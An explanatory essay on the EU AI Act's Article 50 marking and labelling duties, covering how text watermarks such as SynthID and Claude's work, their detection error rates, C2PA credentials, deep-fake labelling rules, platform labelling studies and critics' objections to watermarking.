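In the tournament, if the seed favours "grey", "grey" loses only when both candidates are "overcast", so it wins 99% of the time. If the seed favours "overcast", "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", which happens 81% of the time. The average is 90%, the same as the model's original probability for "grey". The green list, by contrast, raises the less likely word above its original probability.

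Stronger definitions require the same balance across a whole response, or across several. Google's configuration for its Gemini chatbot meets the single-response definition by leaving a token unmarked if the same four-token context has already occurred in that response. This configuration somewhat reduces the variety between different answers to the same prompt. SynthID-Text also has a distortionary setting, with more than two candidates in each match, which makes the watermark stronger and the text somewhat worse.

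### Whether the watermark makes prose worse

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, argues in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that this method of watermarking makes text worse "by definition". He says that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing and that he wants the best word at every point, but that a watermark must sometimes make the best word less likely and a worse one more likely.

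Gruber's argument has force against the green and red lists his article describes, which lower the chance of the best word from 90% to 83.4%, but it fails against a non-distortionary tournament. The tournament lowers that chance to 81% for some seeds and raises it to 99% for just as many, so it averages 90%. An unmarked model would also write "overcast" one time in ten, because it too uses a random number to choose the word. Gruber compares the watermark with a model that always takes its top-ranked word, which chatbots do not normally do. His complaint applies to random sampling, which Claude used before it had a watermark.

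The gap in this defence is that Anthropic has not disclosed the settings of its version, including the context length and the rules for repeated contexts, according to the outside audit *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026). Anthropic's statement that only the source of randomness changes fits a non-distortionary configuration, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

Google also sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared users' ratings of about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

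Gruber considers these ratings worthless as a measure of prose. He points out that nobody gives an answer a thumbs-down because it names bananas where pineapple would have been better. He is right that the ratings are crude, since they can rule out a large drop in usefulness but a small loss of precision could easily go unnoticed.

Dathathri and colleagues also had raters compare marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The raters found no significant difference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The answers came from Gemma 7B, a small model, and style was not rated separately, so the comparison does not quite settle the matter for writers who are particular about style. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures.

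Evidence on whether text watermarks lower quality is mixed. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, concludes that current methods do not lower it significantly. Desyatirikov cites studies that found marked models less useful in later tasks and worse at following instructions. The effect evidently depends on the method and the strength of the watermark. If the company uses SynthID-Text's non-distortionary setting, the mathematics is better evidence than the ratings, because it also covers differences too small for anyone to notice.

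Gruber also objects that a watermark in a private conversation does nothing for the user, and he finds it offensive that anything besides his own needs should influence the text. Testing the prose cannot answer this objection because it does not depend on quality.

### Content Credentials for files

A Content Credential is a signed statement, unlike a watermark, which gives a probability. It follows C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When Claude creates a supported file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, the software adds a short metadata record stating that Claude made or processed the file. It signs the record cryptographically so that other software can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since.

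Any tool that supports the C2PA standard can read the record without a secret key, whatever the size of the file. Camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs use the same standard to record where a picture came from. OpenAI began adding these records to DALL-E 3 images in 2024. The records can also describe edits, including those made by people.

The record is stored in the file alongside the content, which is why it gets lost. If the policy officer copies a paragraph from a signed document into an email, her computer copies the characters but not the metadata. A watermark is copied with the text because it is a pattern in the choice of words.

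Like the IPTC, Puccetti found that no single method meets all of the Act's requirements. Signed metadata is hard to forge but works only with richer file formats. Watermarks that survive editing are easier to forge. Either type of mark can be lost through ordinary handling or removed deliberately, so a missing mark is weak evidence that content was made without AI.

Like a watermark, a credential doesn't show what a person contributed. If the officer asks Claude to draw a chart from figures she collected, the image file records that Claude processed it, but not that she collected the figures.

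### The Claude rollout

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that every Claude model launched in the EU on or after 2 August would mark its output from its first day, and that older models would follow. The original support article did not explain how the text watermark worked, and Gruber at first guessed that it used invisible characters. The explanation came on 14 August, after several days of criticism.

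The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) says marking began on 2 August. But Anthropic's explanation on 14 August still referred to "future Claude models", so the date determined only which models had to have a watermark at launch. Models already in use did not gain one that day.

Anthropic extended text watermarks to older models in the autumn. Its table of models listed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 without a text watermark on 23 September, but Desyatirikov found that it listed both as marked by 8 November. Anthropic now lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, or two related settings.

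The watermark appears in all of Anthropic's own products, including the chat app, the coding tool Claude Code and the interface for outside developers. It also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Content Credentials appear only in products where Claude can create files.

#### Worldwide marking

Anthropic's decision to mark text worldwide puzzled some specialists. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka pointed out that the watermark acts only while the model generates text and needs no separate model, so the company could apply it to EU users alone. Someone replied that a provider cannot know where a text will end up. United Nations University says worldwide marking is not legally required and suspects that a single system is cheaper to run.

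OpenAI later limited its own watermark rollout in ChatGPT to the EU, which shows that a regional limit is technically possible. However, text that ChatGPT writes for someone in Canada will carry no watermark, even if a Belgian company then publishes it.

#### Access to the detector

In mid-August Anthropic had no detector to offer but promised one soon, and its text detector is now in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply, as can selected companies that need to check their own Claude output. The policy officer's charity might qualify as a civil society group, but a freelance writer who wants to check her article for a mark before sending it to an editor probably would not qualify. Anyone can check files with the free Claude Content Checker.

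#### Anthropic's stated limits

According to Anthropic, a detected mark shows that Claude may have processed the content. The ideas, data or original text may have come from someone else, and people may have changed or excerpted the result. Text without a detected mark may still come from Claude, for example if it is very short or an older model produced it before marking began. It may also come from another company's AI, which Anthropic's key cannot detect.

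The watermark does not identify the user, the organisation or the conversation. Anthropic also states that the watermark does not affect ownership, authorship or legal responsibility. The legal position therefore does not treat Claude as the author, even if a reader concludes otherwise from the word "detected".

The August explanation included no error rates. The Next Web observed that Anthropic had published nothing on how often its detector flags unmarked text or misses marked text. An editor needs those figures to judge how much to trust a result.

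### Marks on edits that the law exempts

The exceptions in Article 50(2) depend on how an edit changes the user's text. The software that adds Claude's watermark works at the model level and handles only a list of possible next tokens and their probabilities. It does not distinguish requests for essays from requests for translations, and it cannot check whether an edit has preserved the user's meaning.

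The Commission exempts translation, but Anthropic marks it because Claude chooses every word. Suppose the policy officer's 600-word draft becomes an 800-token translation and, as in the worked example, 60% of the model's tokens are green. The translation then has 480 green tokens and scores 5.66, as would an 800-token essay that Claude wrote from a one-line prompt.

When Claude only corrects the officer's spelling, it may generate the whole draft again, but nearly every token is certain in advance because it is copying her words. If only ten tokens involve a free choice, the expected surplus is one green token and the score is 0.07, far too low to detect. Gruber warns that people who proofread with Claude risk having "the whole thing" flagged as generated by it. That risk is small for light corrections, but it becomes real if the officer asks for a restructured draft, because Claude then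 writes new sentences even if every idea in them is hers.

The legal test is whether the content has changed substantially, while the strength of the watermark depends on how many open choices the model made. The two criteria give the same result for a corrected comma or a full rewrite, but different results for translation, and possibly for polishing that changes many words without changing the meaning.

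To follow the exceptions exactly, Anthropic would have to classify each request and switch the watermark off for exempt ones, including those that arrive through other companies' apps. A mistake could leave unmarked some text that the law requires it to mark. Extra marks are lawful, so marking everything is safer for the company, but the drawbacks fall on users. The software developer James Padolsey, whom Gruber quotes, objects that Anthropic's approach "discards distinctions the law expressly attempted to preserve". He is right about translations, and the extra marks partly justify the complaint of users who regard Claude as only a tool.

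### What OpenAI and Google do for text

When Anthropic announced its watermark, OpenAI was marking images and audio but not text. On 5 October 2026 OpenAI introduced textGrain, a text watermark that also works through word choice. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The company has been more cautious than Anthropic in several respects.

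Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex was to carry the watermark in the EU within weeks. Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own products can switch it on anywhere, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, which shows whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and reveals nothing about the user.

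OpenAI reported that, with a target of 1% false positives, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Rates for mathematics were substantially lower, as expected for text with less freedom in wording. OpenAI also said that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tested, including SynthID for text, but gave no figures for the comparison.

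With a 1% false-positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how common AI text is. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them. The detector should find 95 of those and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so about one flagged essay in twelve is a false alarm. If ChatGPT wrote only 10 of the 1,000, the detector should flag nine or ten correctly and about ten wrongly, so about half of the flagged essays would be false alarms.

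Google has watermarked text in Gemini since 2024, which Dathathri and colleagues believe was the first large-scale use of text watermarking. According to Information Age, Google now applies its SynthID watermark to most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) reported on 2 December that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had generated a text. Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, told Byrne he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

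## Visible labels on deep fakes and public-interest text

People without access to a detector can still learn that content is artificial if the deployer labels it. Article 50(4) requires this only for deep fakes and text that informs the public on matters of public interest, which is far less content than the provider's marking duty covers.

### What counts as a deep fake

According to *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024), the term "deep fake" refers to images generated or manipulated with deep neural networks. Many people associate it with fabricated videos of politicians and celebrities. The Act's definition is wider and includes images, audio and video of objects, animals and places. The European Commission divides this definition into four criteria, and content must meet all of them to count as a deep fake.

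The first part, resemblance, requires the content to be very similar to its subject, though not identical. The deployer has to compare the two objectively and consider how far the content reproduces the subject's distinctive features.

The second part of the definition is that the subject must be "existing", which the Commission reads broadly to cover anything that exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. A realistic video of a woman who never lived can therefore be a deep fake. Content falls outside the definition if it shows something impossible that has no potential to mislead, such as a dragon, a person flying unaided or an elephant driving a car.

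This reading stretches the word "existing", because a woman who never lived does not exist in the ordinary sense. Before the Guidelines appeared, legal scholars disagreed about how far the definition reached, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Łabuz, argued in 2025 that the definition should not be limited to directly identifiable people, subjects or events. The Commission relies on the rule's purpose, since an invented eyewitness can deceive the public as effectively as an imitation of a real one. If a court preferred the literal wording, many entirely synthetic people and scenes would need no label.

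The third part lists the possible subjects: persons, objects, places, entities and events. The Commission takes "objects" to include buildings and consumer goods, and "entities" to mean animals and other living things. Almost any realistic picture therefore meets the first three parts, and most hard cases depend on the fourth.

Under the fourth part, the content must falsely appear either authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns where the content came from and how someone made it, while truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is correct. An AI-generated picture of a council vote might show every raised hand correctly and still be a deep fake, because it looks like a photograph taken in the room.

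Content can be a deep fake without the deployer intending to deceive anyone. One of the European Commission's examples is a video in which a realistic avatar of a company's chief executive congratulates employees on the past year's results. By the Commission's reasoning, the video would be a deep fake even if the chief executive had written the whole speech.

Deployers must consider how the content will appear to the audience they can reasonably foresee, including children, older people and others who know little about AI. Content that would mislead only those people may still be a deep fake. This is stricter than the test for chatbots in Article 50(1), which depends on what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. But deployers do not have to allow for every later viewer. For example, a company that puts a video in a staff newsletter does not have to assume the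 general public will see it.

What the audience expects can also take content outside the definition. Cinema audiences, for example, do not assume that the landscape behind an actor is real. The Commission's examples include these contrasts:

| Deep fake | Not a deep fake |
|---|---|
| An altered image of two real footballers in front of what looks like a stadium | A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower |
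| Cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters discussing the news | AI voices for fictional characters in an audiobook, if nobody is deceived about who is narrating |
| An advertising image that makes a product look better than it is | A real car against an AI-generated landscape, if the advertisement does not mislead people about the car |
| A film actor whom AI has made look younger | Unaltered actors in front of an AI-generated prairie |

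The prairie may fill most of the screen and the changes to the actor's face only a small part of it, so the test is whether AI has changed something that the audience takes to be real, not how much of the picture it produced. For the same reason, removing a passer-by from the background of a picture will often be insignificant, but substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may make it a deep fake.

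### Films, satire and other creative works

A deep fake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar work must still be disclosed, but the deployer can do this in a way that does not spoil the work. To explain why, the Act's introductory passage on the European Commission's *Recital 134* page refers to freedom of expression and freedom of the arts and sciences.

This lighter rule is narrow because "evidently" means the audience must be able to recognise the kind of work from its style, its setting or their own expectations. An altered image that mocks a politician's decisions by putting him in a ridiculous scene qualifies, as does a film with a digital replica of a dead actor. A teleshopping video with simulated customers does not qualify. Nor does an image that falsely suggests a celebrity took part in some activity, unless it has a satirical, fictional or similar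 purpose. The Commission says a deep fake that is both creative and informative needs the standard label, because the informative side always prevails.

Companies that sign the labelling section of the Code of Practice still have to use an "AI" icon or an equivalent label for creative works, but they have more choice about where to put it. On a website, it can go beside the video instead of on it. A cinema or gallery can put the notice on the ticket or in a leaflet, and a distributor can print it on a disc's packaging.

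The European Commission's Code also mentions end credits, although it requires disclosure by the time people are first exposed to the deep fake. A viewer who learns from the end credits that AI altered the lead actor's face has already watched the whole performance. A notice on the ticket or in the opening credits fits the Act better.

### Text that informs the public

AI-generated or manipulated text comes under Article 50(4) if it meets three conditions, which the European Commission explains as follows:

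- **Published:** a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they have to pay. Private correspondence, internal company networks and small closed chat groups do not count.
- **Meant to inform the public:** it aims to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts.
- **On a matter of public interest:** it concerns something relevant to society that merits debate or scrutiny, such as politics, public services, health, the environment or consumer safety. Local matters count too.

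An AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision meets all three conditions. So does a storm warning that a weather institute posts on social media, or a lifestyle article, partly rewritten by AI, that compares how diets affect a disease. The duty does not cover fantasy novels or a consultant's advice to a client. It covers product descriptions only if they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

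A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it is not published, so it needs no label. A news site that posts the same summary for its readers must label it unless the editorial exception applies. The policy officer's report on school meals would also meet the three conditions once the charity put it on its website, so it would need a label unless the same exception applied.

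The duty to label text has no exception for standard editing like the one for providers. The Commission lists an AI-supported translation of an article among the texts that need no label because a human has reviewed them. This implies that an unreviewed translation of an article on a matter of public interest would need a label, even if a journalist wrote the original and the provider did not have to mark the translation.

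### The editorial exception

Text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Neither a thorough review nor editorial responsibility is enough on its own.

For the European Commission, human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text. They must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief has, and uses, the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.

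According to the Commission, correcting spelling and grammar is not a sufficient check, nor is having an editorial policy or approving a text without engaging with what it says. A second AI system cannot take the human's place. In the Commission's example, a site that uses one AI system to write articles and another to edit them must label those articles if a person checks only the grammar.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. An individual, an editorial board or a publishing company can hold it. The Commission says the public should be able to find the holder's identity and contact details, for example in a website's legal information. Readers of an unlabelled article may therefore learn who is legally responsible for it without learning that a chatbot wrote it.

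The Commission says that any substantive AI intervention after the review, such as modifying, supplementing or reformulating the text, voids the exemption. Given the word "substantive", an automatic spelling correction would probably not count. It is less clear whether the exemption still applies if a publishing system shortens an approved article to fit a phone screen, since that could remove a qualification the editor thought essential. A cautious publisher would have someone read the shortened version.

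The exception may be difficult to enforce. Media companies that sign the European Commission's Code can rely on the editorial procedures and professional standards they already follow. Other signatories must have a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review, but they do not have to document the review of each text. This spares small organisations a lot of paperwork, but an inspector who asks about one article may find no record that anyone followed the policy.

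### One article, four ways to publish it

Suppose a local news site asks a chatbot for an article about a town council's decision to close a swimming pool. The site could publish it in four ways.

| What happens before publication | Is a visible label necessary? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The site publishes the draft without review | Yes | Nobody has reviewed it |
| An employee corrects the grammar | Yes | The check does not cover the substance |
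| An editor checks the facts against the council's minutes, has the power to reject the article and approves it; the publisher holds editorial responsibility | No | Both conditions of the exception are met |
| The editor does the same, and then a chatbot rewrites the article for a livelier tone | Yes | Substantive AI changes after the review void the exception |

In the fourth case, the editor could review the rewritten version, which should restore the exemption. Reviewing only the first version is not enough, because the chatbot might have introduced an error, such as turning a proposed closing date into a final one.

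If the editor in the third case finds nothing to correct, the site will publish the same words as in the first case, but without a label. The missing label therefore means that the publisher should have had someone check the article and accepted responsibility for it, not that a person wrote it. This weakens the objection that this part of the law treats AI as an agent.

The chatbot's provider must mark the draft in all four cases, and in the fourth it must also mark the rewrite. The editor's approval does not remove that mark.

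### No editorial exception for deep fakes

Suppose the news site illustrates the reviewed article with a photorealistic AI-generated picture of the councillors voting. The same editor checks the picture against the minutes, finds that it shows the vote correctly and approves it. The publisher takes responsibility for both the article and the picture. Only the picture needs a label, because Article 50(4) has no editorial exception for deep fakes.

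Recital 134 does not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that an editor can check the claims in an article, but readers may still mistake a generated picture of the meeting for a photograph after an editor has approved it.

The rule can have odd results. A columnist can publish a column written entirely by a chatbot without labelling it, once an editor has reviewed it. A designer who spends days directing a realistic AI-generated advertisement may have to label it, although she did more of the creative work than the columnist. Human responsibility can exempt text from the visible label, but not deep fakes, and it exempts neither from the provider's hidden mark.

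### The Code's labels and icons

Article 50(4) does not prescribe the design of a label. Signatories of the European Commission's Code agree to use a label whose main element is the capital letters "AI", unless national language law requires a different abbreviation. They can use one of the EU's free icons or design their own. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* page describes three icons:

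| Icon | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic "AI" icon | AI was involved, or the deployer wants to add its own wording | A deep fake video with the words "voices generated with" before the icon |
| "AI" with "GENERATED" | AI generated the whole deep fake or text | An invented video of a politician |
| "AI" with "MODIFIED" | AI changed part of existing human-made content | A photograph of an empty flat to which AI has added furniture |

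The Code encourages signatories, but does not require them, to state whether content is AI-generated or AI-modified and what the AI system changed, such as a face. The plain "AI" icon satisfies the Code's design rule for visual labels, so a photograph with one altered face can carry the same label as an entirely synthetic scene.

The Commission reserves the "GENERATED" icon for content with "no human-created elements or human editorial control (apart from prompting)". AI generated the whole picture of the councillors, but an editor checked and approved it, so on a strict reading this icon does not fit. The "MODIFIED" icon does not fit either, because there was no original photograph. That leaves the basic icon, which gives readers the least information. The definition also treats all prompting the same, whether the user typed five words or spent a week refining the instructions.

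Before choosing the icons, the Commission tested designs with users in several member states. People noticed all of them, but versions with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer. The Code gives no figures for these tests. It states that labels show that content has an artificial origin, not whether people can trust it. Using an icon does not prove that a deployer has complied with the Act, and labelling a deep fake does not affect whether it can qualify for copyright.

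The Code's placement rules depend on the medium. A label on an image or video must be visible without a click, for instance in the top right corner. In a video, it must appear at the beginning, again after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and, where possible, at regular intervals. An audio deep fake normally starts with a short spoken notice. For text, the label can go near the headline, and where appropriate the publisher can label only the part that AI generated or changed. For example, a news site could label only the budget summary in an article that combines a reporter's account of a council meeting with an unreviewed AI summary of the budget.

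### How often social media platforms label deep fakes

Many people see deep fakes on social media, where the person who posts one may have no duty to label it. Rijsbosch and colleagues studied how often deep fakes carry a label on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They based their standard on the Digital Services Act, which covers deceptive content whatever tool produced it, and used the Commission's Guidelines to decide what counted as a deep fake.

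At the end of August 2026, the researchers searched each platform for 15 keywords related to public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake". After removing duplicates and unsuitable posts, they had 10,722 posts with images or videos. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They judged each post as it would appear to someone with little digital experience who watched it once at normal speed.

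They identified 75 deep fakes, 43 of which came from the searches for risk-related keywords. Only 14 of those 43, or 33%, carried an AI label on the platform. With so few cases, a standard calculation gives a wide margin of error, from about 20% to 48%. The deep fakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views. The AI-generated material in the sample included invented war footage, many depictions of politicians, and deep fake clips hidden in longer compilations.

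The true labelling rate could be lower still, because the researchers counted a post as AI-generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs, and so may have missed the most convincing deep fakes. They also found the Commission's criteria hard to apply. When two of them judged the same posts separately, their agreement on the main questions ranged from 0.59 to 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, but a small company deciding whether its own video needs a label may have nobody to consult.

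The 33% figure measures how often viewers saw a label, whether or not anyone was obliged to provide one. It does not measure compliance with Article 50(4), because that provision does not bind platforms that host deep fakes or people who make them for personal purposes. The collection also included posts from as far back as August 2023, three years before the duty applied.

In a separate test on 21 September, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the files to every platform that accepted the format and checked a day later whether the platform had added a label. The table compares the results with the share of all collected posts that carried a label.

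| Platform | Test uploads with a label | Posts with a label, risk keywords | Posts with a label, AI keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 19% | 74% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 11% | 50% |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 1% | 18% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5% | 33% |

The last two columns include genuine photographs and videos, so X's 1% could mean that it labels less AI content or that the searches found less of it there. The test uploads avoid that problem because every file was artificial. Together, the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

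Few of the failures were due to missing marks, since 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signs of AI. All four platforms labelled the files from Google's Gemini. TikTok and YouTube did not label the files from OpenAI, although those files carried both signed metadata and a watermark.

The researchers also downloaded the posts where they could and rechecked the files. Most of the original metadata was gone, but OpenAI's and Google's tools could still detect their own signals. If someone downloads such a video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may therefore have to look for a watermark to recognise it as AI-generated.

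## The objection that labelling treats AI as an agent and not a tool

Lawmakers wrote Article 50 to address deception, but the loudest protest against it came from people who use a chatbot to improve their own writing. It began in August 2026, after Anthropic announced that Claude would watermark text worldwide and that users could not turn the watermark off.

### The protest among Claude users

In *No way to opt out*, the Rands in Repose blogger was "furious" that his own writing would be marked if he used Claude to assist with it. No subscription, not even an enterprise one, let users opt out, and at the time only Anthropic could check a text for the mark. Slashdot quoted Forbes on a "firestorm on X", where users feared that AI-assisted writing would carry a permanent "scarlet letter", a mark of shame.

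The internet law scholar Lilian Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, describes the same fear among small business users and on Reddit, where people worry that a watermark will brand their work as wholly AI-generated even if Claude did only part of it or they reviewed the result. Some fiction writers have been especially vocal, because hostility to "AI slop" (cheap, mass-produced AI content) could ruin their reputations. One developer, Guillaume Meyer, released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. He said he did so because he disliked Anthropic's method, not to help anyone cheat. Edwards points out that Meyer did not break the AI Act, since its marking duty binds only providers, though he may have broken Anthropic's terms of service.

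In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick (2026) sympathises with the anger but thinks people have misjudged its cause and target. He blames the Act more than Anthropic. In his view, the Act addresses "a threat that never really materialized" and mostly burdens people who use the technology properly. Rijsbosch and colleagues found invented war footage and fake politicians on social media, which makes the first claim hard to accept, but his claim about the burden doesn't depend on it.

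### Boucher's complaint of 2023

Tim Boucher, a Canadian author who makes books with generative AI, had raised the objection about three years earlier, when no EU law required a watermark. He was responding to a TechCrunch article about Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission. In June 2023 Jourová urged companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code on disinformation to label AI-generated content. Boucher's post probably dates from the same summer, since it describes the Digital Services Act and the AI Act as still to come.

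Jourová said she saw no right for machines to have freedom of speech. Boucher replied that nobody had claimed one, and that the right at stake belonged to "the human operators of those machines". TechCrunch wrote that labels would let people see immediately that a machine, not a person, had created the content. Boucher called this silly, because there is "basically ALWAYS a human involved somewhere" and the technology only amplifies human creativity.

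He also complained that officials imagine someone scrolling through a social media feed and noticing the words "AI generated", but never explain what is supposed to happen next. He suspected they hoped, without saying so, that the person would start thinking critically and reject the content as false.

### Padolsey's calculator

Other critics have most often repeated the developer James Padolsey's comparison with calculators. In *Anthropic's Weak Watermarks Appease a Weak Law*, which Gruber reproduced at length on Daring Fireball, Padolsey argued that the law's reasoning could equally have applied to calculators when they were new, if their results had carried some telltale trace. He wrote that people treat a sum the same whether a brain or a calculator produced it, and that they accept spellcheckers too. In his view, people become suspicious of assistance only when the tool can write a whole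 sentence, which he called "a moral premium placed on difficulty itself".

Padolsey also expected ordinary users to come under suspicion, while people who set out to deceive would rewrite the text and so remove the mark. His own web app, Declaude, which turns text that sounds AI-written into plain prose, can do this in one step. Edwards is similarly pessimistic and expects most people to accept automatic marks and the unscrupulous to evade them, as happened with mandatory labels on spam.

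If people who intend to deceive are more likely than others to remove a watermark, a detected mark is weaker evidence of dishonesty than many users fear. Suppose that 1,000 people publish texts that Claude helped to write, and that 100 of them intend to deceive. If half of the deceivers remove the watermark and nobody else does, 950 marked texts remain, of which 50 are deceptive. That is about 5%, compared with 10% of all the texts. Readers who take the mark as a sign of cheating therefore have the inference backwards, but their accusations can still hurt honest writers.

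Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, published his own criticism on 12 August. Its public summary calls the watermark "a terrible idea, first and foremost for philosophical reasons", but leaves open whether those reasons include the objection that labelling treats AI as an agent and not a tool.

### Gruber's demand that a tool serve only its user

Gruber also uses the word "tool", but he makes a different argument. He accepts that a language model has to trade quality against speed and cost, because all three matter to him as the user. On Daring Fireball, he called it unacceptable for a tool to give up any clarity to plant clues about where a text came from. His complaint cannot be about credit, because he objects to the watermark even in private conversations, where nobody can lose credit.

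In *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber answered readers who thought he had overlooked the randomness in how every chatbot chooses words. He accepts that randomness because it improves the output, since models write worse prose when they always pick the top-ranked word. But he objects to word choices that serve somebody else's purpose. A mathematical proof that the watermark leaves the average word choice unchanged would not satisfy him, because the choices would still serve that purpose.

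Ordinary tools often fail this test. Cars carry number plates for the benefit of the police and other road users, and many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots that identifies the machine, yet people still regard both as tools. People more often demand undivided loyalty of a lawyer or an accountant. Gruber's demand may still be reasonable, because word choice matters more to a writer than yellow dots do to someone printing an invoice, but he needs an argument for it beyond calling the chatbot a tool.

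### The argument in four steps

The critics rarely set out the whole argument. Put together, the complaints about credit come to this:

1. A mark or label means that a machine made the work.
2. In fact a person made the work, with the machine as a tool.
3. Readers who learn of the mark or label give the person less credit.
4. The law therefore attributes the work to the wrong maker, at that person's expense.

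Boucher supplies the first two steps by attacking the phrase about machines and insisting that a human is always involved. The third comes from users who fear that a label would be a scarlet letter. Padolsey supports the second step and protests against the third by comparing people who use AI to accountants, whom nobody thinks less of for using a calculator.

The steps do not all depend on one another. A label that means a machine made the work is false if a person made it, even if no reader sees the label. A true label might also lead readers to withdraw credit. For example, a note that a novelist dictated a book to a secretary would be accurate, but some readers might still wrongly suspect that the secretary wrote the best parts. If the first step fails and the third holds, critics can still complain that labels mislead, but not that the law attributes the work to a machine.

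Earp (2026) states the second step more carefully in *Watermarks are not the solution*, a post about a paper written with three colleagues. The four argue that even perfect detection might correlate poorly with how much a person contributed intellectually, which Earp thinks is what many people who try to detect AI text want to know. The argument requires only that the mark measures something other than this contribution, not that the person is the sole maker of the work.

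### Complaints about quality, errors and privacy

Most critics made several complaints at once. Reece (2026) finds the case against watermarks compelling for that reason and lists three complaints: quality ("maybe"), false positives with quoted or lightly edited text ("likely") and central control of the keys ("yes"). Users also worried about privacy. Resolving any of these complaints would not affect the objection that labelling treats AI as an agent and not a tool.

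| Complaint | What would settle it | What would remain of the tool objection |
|---|---|---|
| The watermark makes prose worse | Proof that the prose is just as good | All of it |
| Detectors flag human writing by mistake | A detector that never errs | All of it, because the detector would correctly flag a person's draft that Claude had rewritten |
| One company controls the key | A detector that anyone can use | All of it, and more people could find the mark |
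| The watermark exposes the user | A mark without personal data | All of it, because the mark would also leave out what the user contributed |

The software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that all the complaints are sincere. His most charitable reading is that people who call watermarks an invasion of privacy do not believe it and are trying to push AI companies into offering Europeans a separate service. That may explain some of the posts, but it hardly fits the fiction writers who fear for their reputations. Those in Europe would have the same fear if only the European service used watermarks.

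Protecting a writer's privacy conflicts with crediting her. Anthropic says the watermark "carries no identifying information", which resolves the privacy complaint but also means that a detector cannot find any sign of the policy officer who researched the school meals report. A mark with her name would credit her, but every reader with a detector could then see that she had used Claude.

### Whether the law names the machine as maker

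The binding articles do not name a maker. Article 50(2) requires output to be detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated", and Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose the same thing. "Artificially" describes how the content was produced, just as "machine-knitted" on a label describes how a jumper was produced without denying that somebody designed it.

#### Wording that supports the critics

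Recital 133, part of the introductory text that explains the articles, is worded less carefully. It calls for technology to detect that output "has been generated or manipulated by an AI system and not a human". The law now contains nearly the same phrase that annoyed Boucher in 2023. This wording treats the system and the human as candidates for the same role, whereas a typewriter would normally be described as the tool a person used to type a letter.

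The recital carries little weight by itself, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the actual provisions. The phrase "not a human" also cannot be literally true of everything the marking duty covers. If an AI system alters a photograph that a person took, the phrase can describe the alteration but not the photograph. The European Commission's Guidelines also describe an AI system as altering content "in accordance with human instructions", and give content based on "a human prompt" as an example of generation. On this account, the system carries out an operation that a person has told it to do.

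Critics' second piece of evidence is the Act's definition of an AI system. Article 3(1) refers to a system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which Recital 12 explains as some degree of independence from human involvement. Legislators who saw AI purely as a tool might have avoided the word "autonomy". But even a robot vacuum cleaner that works out its own route has some autonomy in this sense, and no one thinks it has intentions. The definition leaves open whether a system has intentions, which is the question that matters for agency in the philosophical sense.

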